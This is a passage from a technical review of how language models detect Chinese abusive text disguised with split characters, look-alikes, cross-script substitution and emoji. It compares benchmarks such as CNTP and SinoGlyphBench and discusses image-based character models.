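| Model and Chinese instruction | Look-alike | Splitting | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, main version | 61.79% | 59.01% | 94.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short version | 51.76% | 51.43% | 80.89% |
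| GPT-4o-mini, long version | 34.87% | 31.80% | 68.64% |
| Qwen-turbo, main version | 85.86% | 83.04% | 94.86% |
| Qwen-turbo, short version | 46.85% | 41.46% | 53.65% |
| Qwen-turbo, long version | 58.46% | 58.56% | 77.84% |

GPT-4o-mini detected 94% of the sentences with traditional forms under the main instruction but only 69% under the long one. This is probably because the mild complaints among the examples made it more reluctant to call a sentence toxic, not because it could no longer read traditional characters. When Yang and colleagues asked it to extract the toxic words from the original sentences, it also found them in nearly every one, yet it judged 14% of those sentences harmless when asked for a verdict.

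Yang and colleagues take the lower rates as support for their main instruction, but confirming this would require knowing how many harmless sentences the models flag under each instruction. With the main instruction, GPT-4o-mini flagged 2.71% of harmless sentences and DeepSeek-V3 2.24%. There are no such figures for the other seven models or for the other instructions, so Qwen-turbo's lead could come from better recognition of altered text or from a lower threshold for flagging.

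The F1 scores, which would normally penalise false alarms, don't resolve this question. GPT-4o-mini's published score is 0.60, but a detection rate of 85.51% with 2.71% false alarms on these sentences gives about 0.91. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or measure something else.

### Ten examples raise detection and false alarms

Yang and colleagues then tried three cheap ways to improve detection of text altered with split characters, pinyin initials and emoji. The first put ten examples of each kind of alteration in the prompt, with the right answer and a short explanation written by a person. The second fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples. The third told the model to look for signs of toxicity, restore any altered words, and then judge the restored sentence.

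| GPT-4o-mini | Splitting | Pinyin initials | Emoji | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.01% | 50.53% | 73.49% | 2.71% |
| Ten examples in the instruction | 87.13% | 92.46% | 88.36% | 3.99% |
| Three-step instruction | 97.34% | 93.64% | 93.85% | 3.15% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.13% | 98.64% | 95.07% | 30.59% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 examples | 97.90% | 98.81% | 97.03% | 32.80% |
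| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.40% | 99.24% | 96.67% | 31.33% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples made the model catch almost every split text but also flag nearly a third of ordinary harmless sentences, a problem Yang and colleagues call overcorrection. One fine-tuned model flagged a message that admired someone for running five kilometres a day. The writer had replaced some words with emoji and joked that their own legs would break, and the model quoted the joke as offensive content.

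Training on ten examples can't have taught the model much about how characters split. Under the stated settings, the model processes up to 16 examples at a time and goes through the data three times, so ten examples would allow only three updates. Yang and colleagues don't say whether any of the examples were harmless. If all ten were toxic, the easiest thing for the model to learn was to answer "toxic" more often.

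On a real platform, fine-tuning on ten examples would add far more false alarms than correct detections. WeChatAI's annotators found 2,000 toxic messages among 50,000 on one chat service. If all 2,000 contained split characters, the fine-tuned model would catch about 780 more of them than the original model, but would wrongly flag about 13,400 more harmless messages. With ten examples in the instruction instead, GPT-4o-mini would catch about 560 more toxic messages and wrongly flag about 600 more harmless ones.

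Including examples in the instruction also raised DeepSeek-V3's detection rate on split text, from 56.00% to 81.83%, while its false alarms rose only from 2.24% to 2.47%. Based on these figures, a moderation team would have little reason to fine-tune.

### Right answers from wrong readings

Native speakers also checked whether the models had interpreted the altered words correctly. With ten examples in the instruction, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the split texts in the sample and DeepSeek-V3 misread 70%. For texts with pinyin initials, the rates were 60% and 68%, respectively. The fine-tuned model misread 74% of the split texts.

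In one example, a sentence insults a man's looks by comparing him to a monkey. GPT-4o-mini misread the split form of 猴 ("monkey") as 狗 ("dog"), which has the same left component. It then misread part of the split word for "discriminate" as a sexual insult, again because of a shared component. The model's answer still counted as correct because the sentence was toxic.

The three-step instruction lowered the misreading rate for split text to 48% and for emoji from 30% to 13%. This suggests that asking a model to restore the words first helps it read them. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 texts each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even with this instruction, GPT-4o-mini detected 97% of the split texts while misreading nearly half of the sample.

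A model can classify a sentence correctly without reading the altered word, because CNTP leaves most of the sentence intact. An angry tone or a second insult may be enough. Replacing the toxic word with an empty box would show how often a model can detect toxicity from the rest of the sentence. If GPT-4o-mini still flagged 80% of the sentences, its 87% on split text would be weak evidence that it can read split characters.

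### The missing group of sentences

Every altered sentence in CNTP is toxic, so a model could score well by treating odd spelling as a sign of abuse, as it could in WeChatAI's test on chat messages.

| | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic sentences** | Tested | Tested |
| **Harmless sentences** | Tested | Not tested |

CNTP would give the same score to two hypothetical models that both detect 97% of toxic sentences with split characters and flag 3% of unaltered harmless ones, even if they treat harmless sentences with split characters differently. Given 科比的米青神带来快乐, a split version of "Kobe's spirit brings joy", one model restores 精神 ("spirit") and accepts the sentence. The other flags it because it has learned that split characters usually hide an insult, so it would also flag harmless text from people who split characters for fun.

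The low false-alarm rates after prompting therefore show only that examples in the instruction did not make the models much more likely to flag ordinary text, not how the models would treat a harmless sentence that looked like the examples. The three-step instruction carries the same risk. It introduces the model as an expert in disguised harmful content and illustrates restoration with toxic words, so the model may turn harmless wording into an insult that the writer never intended.

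A control group would consist of harmless sentences altered in the same eight ways and to the same degree. Another team could create one without collecting new posts, since CNTP is public and contains 2,696 harmless sentences. If false alarms stayed near 3% on the altered sentences, the gains from prompting would mostly reflect better reading of the altered text or better use of context. If false alarms rose to 50%, much of the gain would probably come from flagging sentences because they had been altered.

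The choice of words to alter would also matter. If the control sentences contained no toxic words, a model might pass by recognising a few common insults in split form. A harder control would include sentences that quote or discuss an altered insult without attacking anyone. The model would then have to recognise the insult and distinguish these uses from an attack.

### Two datasets that include altered harmless text

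Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) came close to this control a year earlier with their dataset *ToxiCloakCN*. They took 2,293 offensive and 2,289 harmless sentences from the same public collection as CNTP, preferring harmless ones that contained words from a list of offensive terms. They altered both groups, replacing 30% of the characters with same-sounding ones in one version and using emoji in another.

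Each model's score was its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences. This measure penalises false alarms, so a model that flagged every sentence would score only about 0.33. With a Chinese instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.796 on unaltered text, 0.727 on text with same-sounding characters and 0.754 on text with emoji. Macro F1 alone can't show whether GPT-4o scored lower on altered text because it missed more offensive sentences, flagged more harmless ones or did both.

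ToxiCloakCN also suggests that the advantage of a Chinese instruction is partly real. With an English instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.709 on same-sounding characters and 0.621 on emoji. If the Chinese instruction had only made the model flag more sentences as toxic, errors on the harmless ones should have cancelled much of the gain. However, the two studies worded their instructions differently, and ToxiCloakCN includes no split characters.

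In their case studies, Xiao and colleagues also found correct answers with wrong explanations. GPT-4o correctly classified one sentence as offensive but mistook an altered phrase for a flippant reference to domestic violence. It labelled another altered word a personal attack but could not explain what the word meant.

Guo and colleagues counted misses and false alarms separately. They collected 500 real posts from the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote), half offensive and half harmless. Every post contained a change based on sound. In the harmless posts, the changes were jokes or typing errors, such as "88" (bābā) for "bye-bye", or 李姐 (Lǐ jiě, "Miss Li") for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand").

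| Model and instruction | Offensive posts detected, out of 250 | Harmless posts flagged, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with the pinyin added | 125 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 136 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 146 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 118 | 15 |

Qwen2.5-72B detected 37 more offensive posts than GPT-4o but also flagged 32 more harmless ones. A test without altered harmless posts would have missed those false alarms and made Qwen2.5-72B look better than GPT-4o. Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason step by step reduced the number of both offensive and harmless posts it flagged, so the instruction mainly made it less likely to flag posts. Adding the pinyin of each post helped GPT-4o more clearly, as it detected 16 more offensive posts and flagged three more harmless ones.

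GPT-4o flagged only 2.4% of the harmless posts, even though the instruction warned that the text might contain same-sounding words, so it did not treat wordplay in general as a sign of abuse. This also limits how much of the detection rates in CNTP can be explained by models flagging wordplay indiscriminately. GPT-4o detected 44% of the offensive posts, not far from its 49% on same-sounding characters in CNTP, so it does appear to have difficulty with altered sounds. Indiscriminate flagging is harder to rule out for its higher rate on traditional forms and for the models that had received examples of disguised abuse.

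Guo and colleagues had no unaltered versions of their posts, so they could not measure how many of the false alarms came from the changed words. Their posts also contain no look-alikes or split characters, which look stranger than 李姐 does. Wang and colleagues later tested the same harmless texts with and without shape-based changes, and found more false alarms with the changes in 2026 models as well.

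## Twelve models of 2026 tested on split and cross-script characters

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced SinoGlyphBench, which contains harmful and harmless texts, each with and without alterations. Among earlier datasets, CNTP had no altered harmless sentences, and the real posts that Guo and colleagues collected had no unaltered versions. Wang and colleagues tested splitting and cross-script substitution on twelve models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

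### Altering the words that decide the label

The benchmark has 980 texts from three existing datasets, including CNTP. Each has one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, and "abusive" ones contain other insults, threats or harassment. "Benign" texts are harmless, even if they quote or criticise an insult, and "context-dependent" ones are too unclear to judge. Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful, and the other two as harmless.

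In each text, annotators marked the few words on which the label depends, called semantic anchors. A program then altered only these deciding words, only the rest of the text, or both. In the harmless sentence 科比带来快乐 ("Kobe brings joy"), the deciding word might be 快乐 ("joy"):

| Part altered | Sentence with split characters |
|---|---|
| None | 科比带来快乐 |
| Deciding words | 科比带来忄夬乐 |
| The rest | 禾斗比带来快乐 |
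| Both | 禾斗比带来忄夬乐 |

If a model changes its answer only when the deciding words are altered, it has probably failed to read them. If it also changes its answer when only other words are altered, it may have needed those words for context or may be reacting to the odd spelling.

To keep the comparison between the two parts of each text fair, Wang and colleagues selected a balanced subset of 157 texts in which both parts have the same number of changeable characters. In the full set, the numbers can differ by up to two.

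Each text has six altered versions, because each of the two kinds of alteration can affect three parts. Every model received each version as text, and models that accept images also received it as an image. Each comparison is between a model's answers to an altered text and to the original, with the same prompt and type of input. The total of 176,916 comparisons is consistent with 24 runs on all 980 texts and 38 on the balanced subset, so the overall averages mostly reflect the full set.

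### How losing a quarter of the right answers costs five points

The alterations lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of harmless texts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points. But only 75.7% of the answers that were right on the original text stayed right on the altered text.

A loss of 24.3% of right answers seems too large for a five-point fall in accuracy. The two figures fit together because the models were right on only about half the original texts, and because some wrong answers became right. The published results by label imply that accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.3%. For 1,000 comparisons, that gives:

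| | Right on altered text | Wrong on altered text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on original** | 381 | 122 | 503 |
| **Wrong on original** | 72 | 425 | 497 |
| **Total** | 453 | 547 | 1,000 |

The models lost 122 right answers and gained 72, for a net loss of 50.

Some of these changes would make no difference to a platform. If a model labels a hostile text "hostile" in its original form and "abusive" in its altered form, it loses a correct answer, although it classed the text as harmful both times. The reverse switch counts as a gain. Neither switch affects the figures for missed harmful texts and false alarms, so those figures are better measures of the practical damage.

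| Label | Right on original | Right on altered text | Right answers that survived | Change in moderation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 51.2% | 46.2% | 73.6% | 5.6 points more missed |
| Abusive | 29.6% | 25.9% | 65.0% | 7.5 points more missed |
| Benign | 89.4% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 5.6 points more flagged |
| Context-dependent | 5.9% | 10.1% | 26.7% | 3.2 points more flagged |

Accuracy rose only on context-dependent texts. The models seldom labelled the original texts "context-dependent", but they probably used the label more often when the writing became harder to read. That label happens to be correct for texts that really are unclear.

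### Intact words help with altered ones

Altering the deciding words did more damage than altering the rest, and altering both did the most.

| Part altered | Fall in accuracy | Rise in false alarms | Right answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding words | 4.4 points | 5.1 points | 77.3% |
| The rest | 2.1 points | 4.8 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | about 4.2 points | 68.3% |

The clearest sign that context matters is in the harmful texts that models missed. Misses rose by 12.5 points when both parts were altered, while the rises from altering each part alone add up to only about 5.8 points, as implied by the overall average of 6.1. With one part intact, a model can often work out the other or judge the text without it. A spammer who disguises only the keywords therefore leaves the model with context it can use.

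Wang and colleagues checked whether the difference in accuracy loss between altering deciding words and altering other words was due to the number of characters altered. Adjusting for that number reduced the difference only from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

But the gap comes mostly from cross-script substitution. On the balanced subset, with text input and the plainest prompt, the models kept 78.2% of their right answers after cross-script changes to the deciding words and 83.6% after changes to the rest. For split characters, the figures were 86.1% and 87.0%, and seven of the twelve models kept more right answers when the split characters were in the deciding words. GPT-5.4 mini kept 69% of its right answers after cross-script changes to the deciding words and 86% after changes to the rest, but for splitting it kept 82% and 79%.

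### False alarms on altered harmless text

Splitting characters in harmless texts raised the models' false alarm rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about 56 more wrongly flagged texts per 1,000. CNTP did not include a control for this effect.

The models' accuracy on benign texts fell by 11.1 points, about twice the rise in false alarms. Most of the remaining drop must have come from answers that changed to "context-dependent", since invalid answers were very rare. On a platform that sends unclear posts to human moderators, altered harmless posts would therefore create more work than the false-alarm figure accounts for.

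The extra false alarms could occur because the models misread the text or because they treat odd spelling as suspicious. False alarms rose almost as much when the deciding words were intact as when those words were altered, which is some evidence for suspicion. But a model can also misread the context and find an insult that isn't there, so the result does not rule out misreading.

### Twelve models, as text and as images

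The table shows the share of right answers that stayed right when both parts of the text were altered. All figures are for the balanced subset and the plainest prompt.

| Model | Text, splitting | Text, cross-script | Image, splitting | Image, cross-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
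| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68.1% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
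| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept more than 90% of its correct answers in every column, while Intern-S1-Pro lost about half of its correct answers. These figures measure stability, not overall quality. GPT-5.5 was correct on more of the original texts than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (71% compared with 67%) but lost more of those answers. Each model started with only about 100 correct answers, so a gap of two or three percentage points is a difference of two or three texts.

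With text input, cross-script substitution did more damage than splitting to every model except Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. The components of a split character are still Chinese, and a model's training data may include some split forms. It probably includes far fewer Chinese words with Japanese katakana inside them. Two annotators, however, preferred the cross-script version in 148 of 200 pairs of altered texts and the split version in 20.

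For the ten models that accept both text and images, cross-script substitution did more damage than splitting in text, but splitting did more damage in images. Survival after cross-script substitution was 67.0% with text and 74.1% with images. After splitting, it was 76.5% with text and 70.2% with images. One likely explanation is that ネ申 looks much like 神 in a picture, while the code for ネ is unrelated to the left half of 神. A picture of 米青 still shows two separate characters, which the model has to recognise and then combine.

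A platform therefore can't solve the problem by turning every post into an image. GPT-5.5 would gain nine points on cross-script forms but lose twelve on split ones. The test images were unusually clean, with large black type on a white background, and included no screenshots or handwriting. Wang and colleagues tried a second font on the two Intern models, and neither font was consistently better.

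### A warning in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt in which they warned the models about deliberate disguises, listed common kinds, including split characters and mixed scripts, and added that disguised writing is not an offence in itself. The table shows the share of right answers in the balanced subset that stayed right after the alteration, averaged over the three choices of which part to alter.

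| Input and alteration | Plain prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Text, splitting | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Text, cross-script | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Image, splitting | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Image, cross-script | 80.7% | 81.7% |

The gains of 1.0 to 1.5 points are much smaller than those on CNTP, where telling GPT-4o-mini to restore altered words raised its detection of split text from 59% to 97%. The plain prompt in SinoGlyphBench already included a notice that the text might be noisy or mix scripts and an instruction to write out the intended message, so the comparison measures only what a warning adds to such a prompt. A moderation team whose prompt lacks an instruction to restore the text might gain more.

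The warning helped more when both parts of a text were altered. With text input, survival rose from 77.8% to 81.2% for splitting and from 66.7% to 70.8% for cross-script substitution. The effect varied widely between models. Intern-S1-Pro rose from 51.9% to 75.8% on split characters and GPT-5.5 from 66.7% to 76.8% on cross-script forms, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1% on cross-script forms. Wang and colleagues do not report how the warning affected false alarms.

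The two Intern models also received a prompt that added examples of altered characters to the warning, such as 咐 written as 口亻寸 or ロイす. When both parts of a text were altered, average survival for splitting was 67.0% with the plain prompt, 78.0% with the warning and 72.4% with the warning and examples. The corresponding figures for cross-script substitution were 54.8%, 63.0% and 60.0%. The examples showed how characters can change but, unlike the worked examples that had helped on CNTP, did not show how to judge a complete text.

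### Reading, restoring and judging

Each model had to produce a label, an exact copy of the visible text, a restored version and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues used these outputs to find the first step that went wrong. They counted a reading error if the copy was less than 85% similar to the text shown, and a recovery error if the restored version was less than 70% similar to the original. If the copy and the restored version both passed but the label was wrong, they counted a judgement error.

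| Result on altered text | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading error | 24.8% |
| Recovery error | 12.0% |
| Judgement error | 32.8% |
| All steps correct | 30.4% |
| Invalid answer | 0.1% |

The models got every step right in only 30.4% of cases, but they gave the right label in about 45%. So around a third of the right labels came with a faulty copy or restoration, much as GPT-4o-mini had flagged toxic sentences in CNTP while misreading the altered words. Some of these faults may be harmless, because a model that copies 米青 as 精 has recognised the character but restored it in the step that required an exact copy. Enough such corrections would count as a reading error.

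The opposite problem affects recovery. In one example, GPT-5.5 left three characters split in its restored version, including 权 in the word for feminism, then judged a hostile post benign. The rest of the sentence was correct, so the restoration passed the 70% test and the failure counted as a judgement error. The classification of errors also depends heavily on the chosen limits. Moving from looser to stricter limits raised the share of reading errors from 17% to 34% and lowered the share of judgement errors from 39% to 27%.

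Other examples fit the categories better. GPT-5.5 misread part of an image in which 体验 ("experience") was split, and restored the word as 本来 ("originally"). In another post, it restored a group's name as a different phrase, which removed the insult.

The models gave the wrong label to half of the unaltered texts, so many of the judgement errors on altered text would probably have happened without the alterations. There is no matching breakdown of the errors on unaltered texts.

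### How firm are the labels?

People also disagreed about the labels. Two annotators labelled all 980 texts independently, and their agreement was κ = 0.333. This measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of texts on which the annotators agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If both used the four labels about as often as they occur in the final data, they would agree on 33% of texts by chance. A κ of 0.333 then means that they actually agreed on about 56%. The models' 50% accuracy on unaltered text looks less poor beside that figure.

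Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels. Each comparison uses the same label for both versions of a text, so a doubtful label doesn't by itself create a difference between them. But if a model reasonably gives a different answer for the altered version, a doubtful label can make that change count as the loss of a correct answer. Part of the disagreement may be between "hostile" and "abusive", which would matter less for moderation, but there is no separate κ for harmful versus harmless.

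The evidence that people can read the altered texts is also limited. The annotators who recovered nearly every altered character saw them one at a time, and only about thirty of the forms were cross-script. Nobody tested whether people give a whole text the same label before and after it is altered, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 75.7%.

### Would the answers survive a plain repeat?

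Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some right answers would become wrong even if nobody altered the text. Wang and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero where possible. Some variation remains because small differences in how a provider's computers process a request can still change the answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested models as judges, found that repeated answers at temperature zero still differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

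SinoGlyphBench has no published baseline from repeated runs, but each model apparently processed the unaltered texts twice, once for comparison with splitting and once for comparison with cross-script substitution. The percentages in its tables for the balanced subset are precise enough to calculate the number of right answers in each run. With text input and the plain prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right on 103 of the 157 originals in one run and 109 in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 90 and 94. Only three of the twelve models had the same total in both runs.

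These totals understate the variation, since an answer that becomes wrong can cancel out one that becomes right. If both changes are equally likely, the average squared difference between the two totals estimates how many answers changed. The estimate is about seven of 157 answers per model, and about half of those would have changed from right to wrong. Roughly 96% of right answers would then stay right if the test were repeated without altering any characters.

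On the same texts, 83.6% survived splitting and 76.2% survived cross-script substitution. Random variation would account for about a fifth of the loss from splitting and a seventh of the loss from cross-script substitution. This estimate is rough because it rests on small differences, but it suggests that most of the loss is real. The changes in accuracy, misses and false alarms are more reliable, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

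Evidence from other tasks suggests that some of the same models vary modestly between runs. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a second round of requests for some prompts changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores and 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran a moderation test five times on models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But their texts were clear-cut and almost all in English, and overall accuracy can stay steady even when answers on individual texts change. Answers on disguised or borderline posts may vary more.

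Wang and colleagues could settle the question by running the original texts several times and reporting how many correct answers stay correct. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends at least five runs for published rankings of models that act as judges.

### Newer models

No published test appears to cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 on altered Chinese characters. The closest evidence comes from slightly older models. In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to restore 3,600 artificial messages that direct readers to a website. A program had disguised the messages with look-alikes, sound-alikes, split characters, extra symbols and altered web addresses. The character error rate in the table is like the word error rate in TextShield's tests, but counts characters. A full restoration also requires the right address and purpose.

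| Model | Character error rate | Messages fully restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 45.7% |

The best models restored almost every character, which suggests that the newest models may do better than those in SinoGlyphBench. However, most messages mixed several kinds of disguise, so the totals don't show how well a model handles splitting. The models also didn't have to decide whether a message was harmful. Results on the two tasks can differ, as with Qwen3.6-Plus, which was among the most stable models in SinoGlyphBench but fully restored only a quarter of the messages in RiskChainBench, where one wrong character in an address is enough to fail.

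*Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (April 2026) also found that changes of shape were the hardest kind of disguise. It tested how well models translate chouxiang, a Chinese internet slang full of puns and disguised words. Recognising a pun on sound helped the models translate it, but recognising a visual disguise did not help.

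## Models that read characters as images

Most defences against altered characters rely on a list of look-alikes, which can be a table, a graph or a set of training examples. A model that receives a picture of each character might not need a list, because 比 and 此 share a right half even if no list contains the pair. The model might handle new substitutions as soon as spammers invent them. But it also has to learn that the resemblance matters, and ordinary training does little to teach this.

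### ChineseBERT's three fonts

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, added images of characters to a BERT-type model to improve its understanding of ordinary Chinese, not to protect it against attacks. They drew each character in three fonts: FangSong (a printed style), XingKai (which imitates quick handwriting) and LiShu (which imitates an ancient clerical script). Each image has 24 by 24 pixels, so the three together give 1,728 brightness values. (The paper gives 2,352, which would fit images of 28 by 28 pixels.) A single network layer turns these values into a vector that represents the character's shape.

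The sound vector comes from the character's pinyin. The program pypinyin chooses the pronunciation that fits the context. For example, 乐 is lè when it means "happy" and yuè when it means "music". A small network then scans the letters and tone in overlapping pairs.

ChineseBERT joins the ordinary character vector **c**, the shape vector **g** and the sound vector **p**, and multiplies the result by a matrix that it learns in training. This is equivalent to giving each vector its own matrix and adding the products:

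**e** = **W**<sub>1</sub>**c** + **W**<sub>2</sub>**g** + **W**<sub>3</sub>**p**.

The combined vector **e** replaces BERT's usual character vector. If someone writes 此 for 比, **e** changes by

**W**<sub>1</sub>Δ**c** + **W**<sub>2</sub>Δ**g** + **W**<sub>3</sub>Δ**p**,

where Δ stands for the difference between the two characters' vectors. The middle term may be small because the characters look alike. The first term takes no account of their resemblance, and the third reflects the difference between bǐ and cǐ. So two of the three sources of information point to the wrong character.

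The layer that processes the character images has a separate weight for every pixel, so a component that shrinks or moves is processed by different weights. For example, 禾 fills the whole square when it stands alone but only the left half in 科. The layer has no built-in way to recognise that both are the same component.

Training could correct for this, but ChineseBERT was trained only on about four billion characters of ordinary web text, so little in its training would have linked 比 and 此. The pictures did help with ordinary text. In a test of finding names in sentences, the F1 score was 81.7 with both pictures and pinyin, 80.1 with pinyin alone and 79.8 with neither.

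In later tests, how well ChineseBERT resisted altered text depended on the attack. On reviews altered by Argot, it did little better than plain BERT and far worse than RoCBert, which had been trained on altered sentences. But it resisted TextBugger much better than plain BERT did.

### One picture instead of 256 numbers

*One Image, No Tokens* describes a model that receives only pictures of characters, whereas ChineseBERT also receives each character's number. The model draws 256 characters as a 16-by-16 grid in a single greyscale image and predicts the next character. A small image network turns each square into a vector, a second network combines information across squares, and the results go to GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. The comparison model uses the same GPT-2 but looks up a vector for each character's number. The two models differ in size by 0.4%.

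On unaltered text, the image model at its best predicted the next character correctly 42.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the number-based model. It also needed fewer rounds of training (epochs). The image model kept its advantage when two newer language models replaced GPT-2, but not on English text, where the number-based model was correct 29.1% of the time after ten epochs and the image model 22.9%.

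The image model also had two extra training tasks, one of which was to name the character in each square. These tasks may have contributed to the difference, which the paper attributes entirely to the form of the input. In an earlier study, the same researchers drew each character separately, and both kinds of model ended at about 39%.

The researchers then hid some of the characters during training. They hid the same ones from the image model and the number-based model, replacing them with grey squares in the image model's input.

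| Characters hidden in training | Point of measurement | Image model | Number-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Epoch 10 | 33.1% | 30.2% |
| 10% | Epoch 10 | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| 10% | Epoch 24 | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| 20% | Epoch 10 | 20.9% | 26.7% |

With 10% of characters hidden, the image model stopped training at epoch 24, when it led the number-based model by more than nine points. The number-based model trained until epoch 47 and reached 30.7%, which closed about half of the gap.

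With 20% of characters hidden, the number-based model led by almost six points at epoch 10. The paper suggests that it could rely on patterns in which characters usually occur together, while the many grey squares disrupted the image network. The published figures for the number-based model conflict, though. Another table for 10% hidden characters gives it 16.2% at epoch 8 and 19.7% at epoch 12, which doesn't fit 26.4% at epoch 10. If the figure for 20% has the same problem, the reversal may be smaller than it looks, or absent.

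### Hidden characters and disguised ones

These results are little evidence of how well the models would withstand attacks, because the researchers trained them on damaged text but always tested them on clean text.

Covering a character with a grey square is also different from replacing it with a similar-looking one. The square removes the whole shape, so the image model had no more information about the missing character than the number-based model did. It could also learn that a grey square means a gap. Replacing 比 with 此 keeps part of the original shape, but nothing marks the character as altered.

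The surviving shape would help only if the image model gives 比 and 此 similar vectors, and the extra task of naming each character rewards the model for distinguishing look-alikes. The small pictures are another reason for doubt. The best model received 8 by 8 pixels per character, but a version with 4 by 4 reached almost the same accuracy, 42.6%, even though a person could not read a Chinese character drawn with 16 pixels. The model may therefore be using the grey values only to identify each character, as a lookup table uses a number, without learning about components.

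Reading characters as images might also help with rare characters, but the experiment could not show this because both models treated every symbol outside the 3,000 most common as the same unknown token.

A direct test would be to train both models on clean text, replace characters in the test sentences with look-alikes, and count how often each model's prediction changes. Also testing random substitutions would show whether the image model's predictions change less often when the new character resembles the old one.

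### Turning a prompt into a picture

There is no need to train an image model from scratch if an existing one can already read. Vision-language models accept both pictures and text and answer in text. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SeeTok, a method that draws the user's prompt as an image and gives it to such a model. The model's image network processes the prompt in place of a tokeniser, so the method is a form of visual tokenisation.

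Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 37.3% on five language tests when it received the questions as text, but 27.3% when it received them as pictures. It could read the words in the pictures, and its score apparently fell because it had rarely seen instructions in that form. After some fine-tuning on pictures of instructions, the average rose to 37.8%. The score on a sentiment test rose from 28.8% to 44.4%, but the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 61.9% to 52.5%.

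Pictures also saved computation, using less than a quarter as many tokens as text on one set of English questions. Xing and colleagues report that misspellings and visual changes harmed SeeTok much less than they harmed the text version. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to Chinese, because an English misspelling usually keeps most of a word's letters, while a Chinese look-alike is a complete character that the image network has learned to recognise as something else.

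### Fused characters

Other tests show that models can fail to read shapes that people find easy. For *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and fused halves of different characters into new shapes. Ten readers identified every idiom.

Nine vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, received the same pictures with three different prompts. The first asked only for the characters, the second explained that each shape combined parts of two characters, and the third added that the answer was an idiom.

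| Model | Plain prompt | Explanation of the fusion | Told it was an idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model named more than 5.2% of the idioms in full. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest partial-credit score, at 24.4%, so some models recovered single characters without identifying the whole idiom. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 that the answer was an idiom lowered its partial-credit score from 15.5% to 1.8%. It may have stopped copying the characters it could make out and guessed whole idioms instead.

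The plain prompt is a doubtful test of reading, because a fused shape is not a character and the prompt includes no instructions for handling it. The low scores with the other prompts are better evidence that the models could not separate and recombine the parts. Human readers can use their knowledge of a limited set of idioms, which would not help with an unfamiliar name or an ordinary sentence.

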